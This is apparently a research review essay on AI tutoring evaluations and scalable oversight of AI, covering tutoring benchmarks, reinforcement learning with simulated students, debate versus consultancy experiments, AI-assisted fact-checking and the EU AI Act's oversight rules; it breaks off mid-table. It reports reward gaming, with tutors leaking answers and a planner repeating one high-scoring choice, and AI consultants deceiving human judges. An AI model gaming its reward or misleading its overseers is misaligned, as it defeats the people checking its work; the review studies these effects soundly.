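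The first five tasks have reference answers, but a teacher's reply doesn't. Macina and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to score replies. They trained it on pairs in which the better reply asked a useful question or offered guidance, and the worse one gave away part of the solution or had fewer of these qualities. In 482 test examples where an expert had improved a novice tutor's reply, the model rated the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose models used as judges did so less than 70% of the time.

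A tutor's "win rate" is the share of conversations in which this scorer prefers its reply to the human teacher's. The table gives results for six of the eight models, all of them now old:

| Model | Word problems solved | Win rate, short prompt | Win rate, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (built for tutoring) | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
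| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (built for mathematics) | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM 7B (Qwen2.5-Math retrained for tutoring) | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

Being good at mathematics doesn't seem to make a model a worse tutor, though retraining a model as a tutor can evidently reduce its solving ability. Macina and colleagues conclude that solving and teaching form a trade-off. Their clearest evidence is SocraticLM, whose win rate was 33 points higher than that of the model it came from, but whose share of problems solved was 15 points lower. Across all eight models, however, the correlation between problems solved and win rate with the short prompt is close to zero (about −0.06). LearnLM solved the most problems and also tied for the highest win rate, and GPT-4o's win rate rose 32 points just from being told how to teach.

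In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) had ten models explain illustrated school science questions. GPT-4o played a pupil and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and encouragement to reason. CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly but scored 2.3 as a tutor, while GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and scored 4.9.

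The researchers conclude that solving ability is necessary for good tutoring but not sufficient. CogVLM2's results show that it isn't sufficient, at least by this grading rubric. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because better solvers tended only loosely to get higher ratings, and GPT-4o gave its own explanations the top score.

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests tutors for children who program a virtual robot by snapping blocks together. Eleven fairly small models answered 17 invented questions from middle-school pupils. A version of Qwen specialised for writing code scored 52%, while two general-purpose Qwen models scored 78% and 79%. Lane and Kageler suggest that training a model to write code can make it a worse teacher.

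About half of that gap comes from two of the eight criteria, brevity and formatting, on which the code model scored 0% and 18%. It also scored 53% for accuracy about the robot and its blocks, against 82% and 85% for the related general-purpose models. It was therefore less expert at this task than they were, so it is a poor example of an expert who can't teach. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a better example. It scored 71% or more on accuracy-related guidance, such as telling pupils what to do next, but 6% on giving a hint instead of the solution, although it was instructed not to give answers away.

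### Training a tutor on a simulated student

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that score well. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used it to train a tutor without any human students. A second language model played the student, on mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. The reward was:

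reward = student's solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0)

The penalty λ is subtracted from the tutor's reward when it leaks the answer. Suppose students succeed every time the tutor states the answer, but only 40% of the time when it gives hints. Without a penalty, the average rewards are 1 and 0.4, so the tutor learns to give answers away. A penalty of 0.75 reduces the reward for stating the answer to 0.25, which makes hints the better strategy.

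| Reward | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only, no reward for solving | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

A modest penalty prevented most of the leaks and reduced the student's success by only about 5 points. Preventing the last few leaks reduced it much more. Without a penalty, the tutor also used shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?" when that sum was the only step left in the problem.

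The student's "later success" in this reward is a poor measure of learning. The simulated student retries the same problem immediately, with the whole conversation still available, so its success is closer to aided accuracy than to teaching value. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new material would be a better measure, and that they have not tried their tutors on real students.

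Which tutor ranks best can also depend on the score used. LearnLM 2.0 got the highest marks from MathTutorBench's scorer and leaked the answer in under 1% of conversations, but it raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 4.3 points. It may have withheld too much help, or the simulated student may have been bad at using hints that would have helped a child; the results are consistent with either explanation.

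Some simulators build in the assumption that students learn. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, trained a system to choose which topic to teach next. If the simulated student has mastered the prerequisites, its chance of answering correctly is:

chance = number of exchanges on the topic / number needed for mastery (up to a maximum of 1)

Otherwise the chance is zero. The quality of the explanation doesn't affect the chance, which is reasonable for studying the order of topics but means that this simulator can't reveal a bad explanation. A later test of the system used a language model as the student, with one model serving as both the tutor and the judge of whether the student had understood.

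Choosing the order of topics well can help real students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tutoring, describes a five-month high-school study of a different system that adapted the sequence of practice problems. Students who used the system did better on an unaided final exam than students who got a fixed sequence.

### Does an assistant help people learn when they ask it to?

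Many people learn from general assistants not built as tutors. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests such assistants on six behaviours that support people's ability to shape their own future, including "Encourage Learning".

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible user messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and took one from each. In a typical "Encourage Learning" message, a student asks for guidance, without a direct explanation, on why a statistic keeps falling as they add variables to a model.

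OpenAI's o3 then scored each reply, starting from 10 points and making deductions, with a minimum score of 0:

- 7 points for giving the final answer
- 5 for giving a method that requires no thought from the user
- 4 for asking no guiding questions
- 4 for leaving out necessary background
- 2 for giving no direction for further learning
- 2 for a confusing explanation or one at the wrong level

In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 after suggesting adding random variables and watching what happened, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0 after explaining the cause outright.

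The 25 models averaged 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 62.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 57.5%. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. The models typically explained the steps in detail and then stated the answer anyway. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Because the messages ask for guidance instead of an answer, a low score partly reflects a failure to do what the user wanted. The test doesn't show how an assistant would treat someone who just asks for the answer. It also covers only one reply, so an assistant that would adjust its help later in the conversation gets no credit for doing so.

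Model judges agreed less about this behaviour than about the others. Agreement between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest having professional educators evaluate the learning measure, and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

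### Failures in real use

Real conversations reveal problems that prepared questions can miss. In *EduWild* (October 2026), Liu, Xiao and colleagues collected and analysed 900 conversations between 35 chatbots and their intended users, mostly students. College educators had set up the chatbots by writing instructions for them. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the conversations for 29 kinds of failure and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 45.

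| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the educator required | 53.8% |
| Did not explain its role or what to expect | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information | 27.1% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% |
| Broke a restriction set by the educator | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% |

A benchmark that checked only for correct answers would have missed most of these failures. But following the educator's plan more closely helps students only if the plan is good, and skipping a step might sometimes be sensible.

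The researchers then added instructions aimed at the six failures that occurred in more than a tenth of conversations. They randomly assigned 200 college students to use ten of the chatbots with or without the additions. These failures fell from an average of 1.41 per conversation to 0.49. Early answers, which were not among the six, rose from 6.0% to 9.8% of conversations.

That side effect could matter more than the improvement, since Bastani and colleagues found harm from a chatbot that would give answers. A simple count of failures gives a missing introduction the same weight as an answer that leaves the student nothing to work out. The students were also role-playing from a short description, and nobody tested what they had learned, so the study can't show whether the additions improved teaching.

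### Do the scores predict learning?

No published study seems to have tested whether real students learn more from tutors with higher benchmark scores. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result, such as learning or success on a task. Evidence about delayed memory or transfer to new problems was especially scarce.

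The closest attempt is *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which uses 553 conversations with 327 students to examine how the difficulty of a tutor's questions relates to whether students get their next problem right. The paper presents this as a preliminary step towards a benchmark based on learning outcomes. That benchmark would still rely on success at the next problem, which comes much sooner than a test a week later.

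Researchers usually check a score against expert opinion. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring with images, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.73 with experts' scores. This is useful evidence that a machine can stand in for an expert rater, but it doesn't show that the experts' ratings predict learning. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own results. Clearer criteria brought a model's ratings of test questions closer to human ratings, but the paper does not claim that this would improve learning.

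Some model judges do not even agree with human raters. Lane and Kageler first tried a small model as the judge for their programming benchmark, and it gave one tutor 91% to 96% for answers that a human rater had scored at 61%.

An average rating can also hide differences in how tutors teach. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies from human tutors and seven older models to the same student mistakes. The larger models came close to expert tutors in overall ratings, but the models generally did less to make students explain their reasoning. If students learn most from explaining their reasoning, tutors with similar ratings could differ a lot in teaching value.

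#### What happens when a score becomes the target

A score that works reasonably well as a measurement can fail once developers train a model to raise it. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduced a score for how well a tutor adapts to a student. The tutor planned five activities and made five choices about each, including how much support to give. Each choice was rated against a description of the student, and the score was the average of those ratings.

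The researchers then trained a model to improve on the lowest-scoring plans. For these cases, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

The model had learned to repeat the best-scoring choice in every activity. If close guidance suits a beginner, for example, giving it in all five activities gets the highest average score. A real student should need less of it by the fifth activity, but the score doesn't account for anything the student learned in the first four. The educators noticed the repetition. They were judging plans on paper, however, so the result shows that the score differed from expert opinion but doesn't show how much students would have learned.

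#### Whether simulated students behave like real ones

Simulated students would be a better substitute if they responded to teaching as people do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the language, behaviour and thinking of several simulated students with those of real students in mathematics tutoring conversations. Telling a language model to act like a student worked poorly. Training it on real conversations worked much better, but the results were still limited.

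To predict teaching value, a simulated student would have to do more than sound like a student. It would have to misunderstand what children misunderstand, benefit from the same hints and forget at a similar rate. The simulated student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment has access to the whole conversation. It also can't get bored or give up, which some people in the fractions experiments may have done.

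#### Checking the scores against trials with people

The classroom trials allow a rough check of the common rule that a tutor should not give away the answer. Bastani and colleagues' results partly support it, since their guided tutor would have scored better on a test for leaked answers than the more harmful plain chatbot. But no score based only on the tutor's replies could have shown how the guided tutor compared with a textbook, because such a score has no comparison group.

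Lira and colleagues' cover-letter study counts against the rule of penalising complete solutions. Their AI tool rewrote the whole letter, so a scorer using that rule would probably have marked it down, yet people learned more with the tool than by practising alone.

Checking a benchmark properly would require many tutors as well as many students, because each tutor supplies only one pair of numbers, its benchmark score and its teaching value. With five tutors, the correlation between the two would need to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with ten, about 0.63. A trial that compares two tutors can show which one taught more, but it can't establish that the benchmark would rank other tutors correctly.

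## Does AI assistance make human overseers better judges?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the training rewards both. This problem grows as models learn things their raters don't know. Researchers call the search for solutions scalable oversight, and most of their proposals use AI to help the human judge. That help could teach people to judge better on their own, or it could improve their decisions only while they have it.

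### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side will tend to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the expert but hears no opposing argument.

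*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) includes an example about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater says that the government banned such flights over US territory, which kept Concorde off profitable routes. The dishonest debater says that the government only paid for research and gave up on the idea, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who hears both debaters learns that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976, which a judge with only the dishonest one as a consultant might not find out.

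In nearly all these experiments, the judge answers the same question the debaters have just argued over, so the results measure aided accuracy. Some recent work isn't meant to help people at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests debate mainly as a way to produce training rewards.

### What judges gain while they have the help

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that debate helps judges on a realistic task. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had the story and could quote short passages. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

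When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy did not differ detectably between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so its dishonest consultants were easy to catch.

This design can't measure teaching value, because someone who hasn't read the story can only guess without help. The judges could have become better at judging debates, though they would still need the debaters. Michael and colleagues showed them the right answer after each debate to help them adjust their strategy. The judges also had room to improve. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

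The story questions also gave judges no reason to favour either answer beforehand. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each session, the judge answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

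| Judges' prior view | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy raised it by 5 points among sceptics and lowered it by 7.5 among people with mainstream views. Mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The paper highlights this gap as an improvement, but about half of it arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. The equivalent gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, could be due to chance.

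Consultants who were wrong did the most damage. When one of them argued against a mainstream judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges in the same position.

The experiment also produced some unaided answers to new claims, since people answered each claim before getting any help with it. Those who judged debates answered almost nine claims each on average. If they were learning, their first answers should have become more accurate from one claim to the next. The table pools early and late claims, so it can't show whether this happened.

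### Does a debate help with other questions?

Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate improves people's answers to a question the debaters did not discuss. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, black-hole images and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

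Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between two specific statements. Two groups read one debate about those statements, and a third group had a consultant instead. Afterwards, one debate group chose between the same two statements again, and the other answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

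| Group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The paper says that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", but the p-value of 1.0 for related questions does not support that claim. In the same-question group, the researchers could compare each person's two answers. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In the related-question group, the two questions were different, so the researchers instead tested whether 52 right answers out of 89 was more than people would get by guessing. The p-value for that test was about 0.14 before the researchers adjusted it upwards to 1.0 to account for the many tests they ran.

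A p-value of 1.0 doesn't rule out transfer. The 95% interval for the group's final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the true figure could be no better than guessing or a good deal better. If it is about 58%, a study would need roughly 270 people, three times as many as this group had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from guessing, even without the adjustment.

Carro and colleagues also point out that the two debate groups finished with almost the same accuracy. However, the interval for the difference between them runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which is far too wide to show that they were equivalent. The groups also started 9 points apart, so they improved by different amounts.

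Even a clear improvement on the related question would not have shown that people had become better judges. Someone who has just read that Concorde carried passengers can work out that a supersonic crash in 2000 might have been a commercial flight, but they may be no better at judging arguments about quantum computers. The second question also came straight after the debate, so the experiment did not test delayed transfer.

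The results differed greatly depending on people's starting beliefs. Among people whose general belief was wrong, accuracy rose from 31% to 48% on the related question and from 20% to 44% on the debated question. Among people whose general belief was right, accuracy on the related question went from 73% to 71%. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs without reliably replacing them with true ones, though chance could explain each of these changes.

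The evidence is better that debate helped people with the question being debated, although 16 points probably overstates the gain. That group started at 41%, which is below chance, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

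Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. The best of the researchers' methods for combining human judges was a vote of three people weighted by their confidence, which was right 65% of the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

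### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

An assistant can also help a judge by finding evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people who checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, and people did better.

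The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these harder sentences. Each group had about 72 people.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

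The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters also accepted more wrong verdicts when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, and they did so without making raters worse on sentences the AI had got wrong.

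One group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, as in a one-round debate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from accuracy without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as anything the other groups read. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Better motivation doesn't seem to solve the problem. With a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, raters without AI did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than raters without AI.

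#### What happened as raters gained practice

The raters did get better at working alone. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round with people from the same pool. By then, search results and quotations no longer helped on the hardest sentences, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make them less accurate once they have improved.

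Nobody knows whether the AI contributed to the improvement. Some raters had worked with it between the two rounds, but the pool had also practised without it and done fact-checking for other teams. The less able raters may also have stopped taking part. No group went without AI throughout, so the study can't separate these explanations.

The existing records might still provide some evidence. Each kind of help in the middle round went to a separate set of raters, so researchers could check whether those given quotations later did better without help than those given verdicts. The comparison would be rough, because all of the raters could also take part in another round with quotations before the final test, and few from each set may have returned. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that aim to teach raters.

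### Why checking an answer can strengthen a mistake

Judges may be unable to correct an AI's mistake even when they have time to investigate it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

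After doing their own research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer often contains several true statements, and finding support for one of them can make the conclusion seem more credible. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

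The questions themselves may also have contributed to the errors. If the AI was wrong where online information is misleading, people might have reached the same wrong answer without seeing the AI's. This is less likely to explain overreliance in general, because the groups in the Google experiment checked the same sentences and differed only in what they saw. Where the AI was wrong, adding its reasoning and verdict to the quotations cut accuracy from 64% to about 45%. Together, the two studies suggest that an assistant should let people look at the evidence before it gives its conclusion.

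Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions from the AI to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful.

A further ten people did the research with no AI at all, and they also averaged 73%. Because this group was small and not randomly assigned, its result can't show that the AI's answer was useless. But its members' scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, against 4 to 6 for people who saw the AI's answer, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Seeing the same answers may have pulled people towards the same conclusions. If so, an organisation would benefit less from hiring several reviewers to catch different errors.

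In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read arguments for both answers before talking to a chatbot. These participants showed no clear difference in overall accuracy, but they were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. People who went straight to the chatbot were right 69% of the time, below the 75% they could have achieved by always accepting its answer.

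The judge's own knowledge also matters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman's team, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The combination may therefore have done better simply because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. That strategy helps only while people know things the AI doesn't, so its benefit will shrink as models improve.

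### The missing experiment

Debate and selected evidence can help people judge better while they have them, but no experiment has shown or ruled out that either makes people better judges later. The closest test is the month-long study of fake news, in which Rani and colleagues found no lasting improvement, but it had no group without AI and its chatbot argued for only one side. They cite research in which lessons on common fallacies improved people's detection of fake news, so the skill seems teachable.

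A proper test could adapt Trattner's protocol, which includes groups that practise without AI or not at all. The AI groups would practise with debates, with a consultant, or with search results and quotations. People would have to be able to judge the claims to some extent without help, unlike questions about a story they can't read. Everyone who practised would learn the right answers afterwards, so feedback alone could not explain a difference between groups. The AI would be wrong on a known share of the claims.

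People would take the final test without AI, at least a week later, on new claims about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If they improved only on the familiar subjects, they probably remembered facts from the debates. Improvement on unfamiliar subjects would be better evidence that they had learned how to judge.

The experiment would need far fewer people if each person answered many questions. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged one debate. With one final question per person, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 1,500 people per group. If each person answered about 48 questions, and scores varied as much as they did among Recchia and colleagues' ten unaided researchers, about 90 people per group would be enough, before allowing for dropouts.

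Overseers will often have some AI help in practice, so the researchers should add a second test in which everyone judges new debates on an unfamiliar subject. People who had practised with debates might do better on this test but no better when judging without AI help, which would mean they had learned to use the assistance well but still depended on it.

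## Which property should evaluation and oversight put first?

A hospital that buys an AI advisor this year has to decide, without results from the missing experiment, which tests the advisor must pass. A better result on one test may mean a worse result on another. Some researchers would put accuracy first, and others the competence of the people in charge. A third proposal is to have the person and the AI judge each case separately, so that the AI can't influence the person.

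### The case for accuracy

A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis today is not helped if their doctor's judgment improves next year. Many users also don't want lessons. Someone who asks late at night whether two medicines are safe together needs a correct answer, and a guiding question would delay it. The proposal to limit AI's accuracy to protect shared knowledge would give today's patients less accurate advice in exchange for a benefit that nobody has measured.

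Involving people can also lower accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to lower accuracy where the AI was better than people and raise it where people were better. These experiments used much weaker AI than today's, so the average is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern still matters because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

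*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when advice helps and when the AI should decide alone. In the model, a person and an AI each have some evidence about an unknown quantity, and part of that evidence is the same. For example, a doctor and an AI might have seen the same blood test. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts the test twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and the model assumes that people always make it.

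Let p be the amount known beforehand, h the amount of evidence the person has, a the amount the AI has, and λ the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 / (p + h)

AI alone = 1 / (p + a)

person with AI = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The term with λ is the cost of the overlap. If p and h are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence, the errors are:

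| AI's evidence (a) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.435 |

The weakest AI makes the person slightly worse, the middle one helps, and the strongest performs best on its own. If the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's would never do worse with the AI than without it.

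Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. But their formulas imply that the AI does better alone only when it has more than half of the person's evidence. If a doctor learns most of what they know about a patient from a physical examination, and the findings never reach the AI, the doctor remains useful however good the AI becomes.

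This argument for accuracy is compatible with teaching. People who learned to recognise shared evidence would remain useful alongside stronger AI. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

### The case for teaching the overseer

An overseer who learned the job from the system they check tends to miss the same errors it does. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone responsible for an AI's output must keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. The person must be able to test an output instead of just noticing that it sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and pass the case to someone else. Being good at one doesn't make up for being bad at another.

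The threshold is lower than full skill at the job. A programmer can forget a language's syntax but must know which conditions the program must always satisfy and how it might fail. Lin and colleagues propose testing overseers without AI, such as by planting a bug for a programmer to diagnose or putting errors in a patient's chart for a doctor to find. If overseers can't reach the threshold, the organisation should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can. It should not keep blaming people for errors they can't realistically catch.

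The boundary with full skill isn't always clear. Lin and colleagues write that doctors don't need to be able to diagnose patients without AI, but one of their checks asks doctors to list the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosing.

They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually, because a working AI hides gaps in the overseer's understanding until something goes wrong. But an organisation that never tests its overseers would discover even a slow decline suddenly. Regular checks are worthwhile in either case, and would show whether oversight declines suddenly or gradually.

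The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies Bainbridge's point about control-room operators to people who oversee AI. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. The article recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot, and demonstrate that they can override it. It also claims that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job alone, but it cites no survey to support this, and the studies of doctors disagree about whether AI has reduced their skill.

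Practice may not be enough, as one of the article's comparisons shows. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading AI model about 94%. An expert who overrode the AI at every disagreement would lower accuracy to about 65%. To be useful, the expert must also know when their own answer is more likely to be right, which a test of unaided accuracy doesn't measure.

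### Does the law require a test of skill?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

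The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article specifies a test of skill or a minimum score, with or without AI.

The Act's general rule on AI literacy doesn't require one either. It used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that they now only have to support its development and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change was meant to accommodate smaller firms, according to interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. Even under the stricter wording, organisations didn't have to measure what employees knew about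 AI or obtain a certificate, according to AESIA's *Article 4*, guidance from the Spanish AI agency. In any case, a doctor could know a lot about AI and still be bad at reading scans.

The competence requirement could still have some effect. After an accident, a regulator might ask how a hospital knew its overseer was competent, and a recent test of the overseer working without AI would be a good answer. But nobody yet knows how regulators will apply these rules. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

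The duty concerning automation bias may be especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. Awareness is also a limited remedy, since warnings in the tissue-image experiments made people copy the AI's mistakes less often but didn't stop the copying entirely.

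Some institutions test understanding separately from correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. A reviewer who finds a proof correct learns little about whether its authors understand it, so the video provides separate evidence.

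A video is a weak test, however, because an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation. Authors would find it harder to prepare for live questions about what would happen if one of the theorem's assumptions changed.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

Article 14 contains one rule about procedure. Before an organisation acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. But the rule doesn't stop both people from seeing the AI's answer before they form their own.

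Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a procedure that does, called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides.

The study used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than one person with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3.

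The reason lies in how each method settles disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
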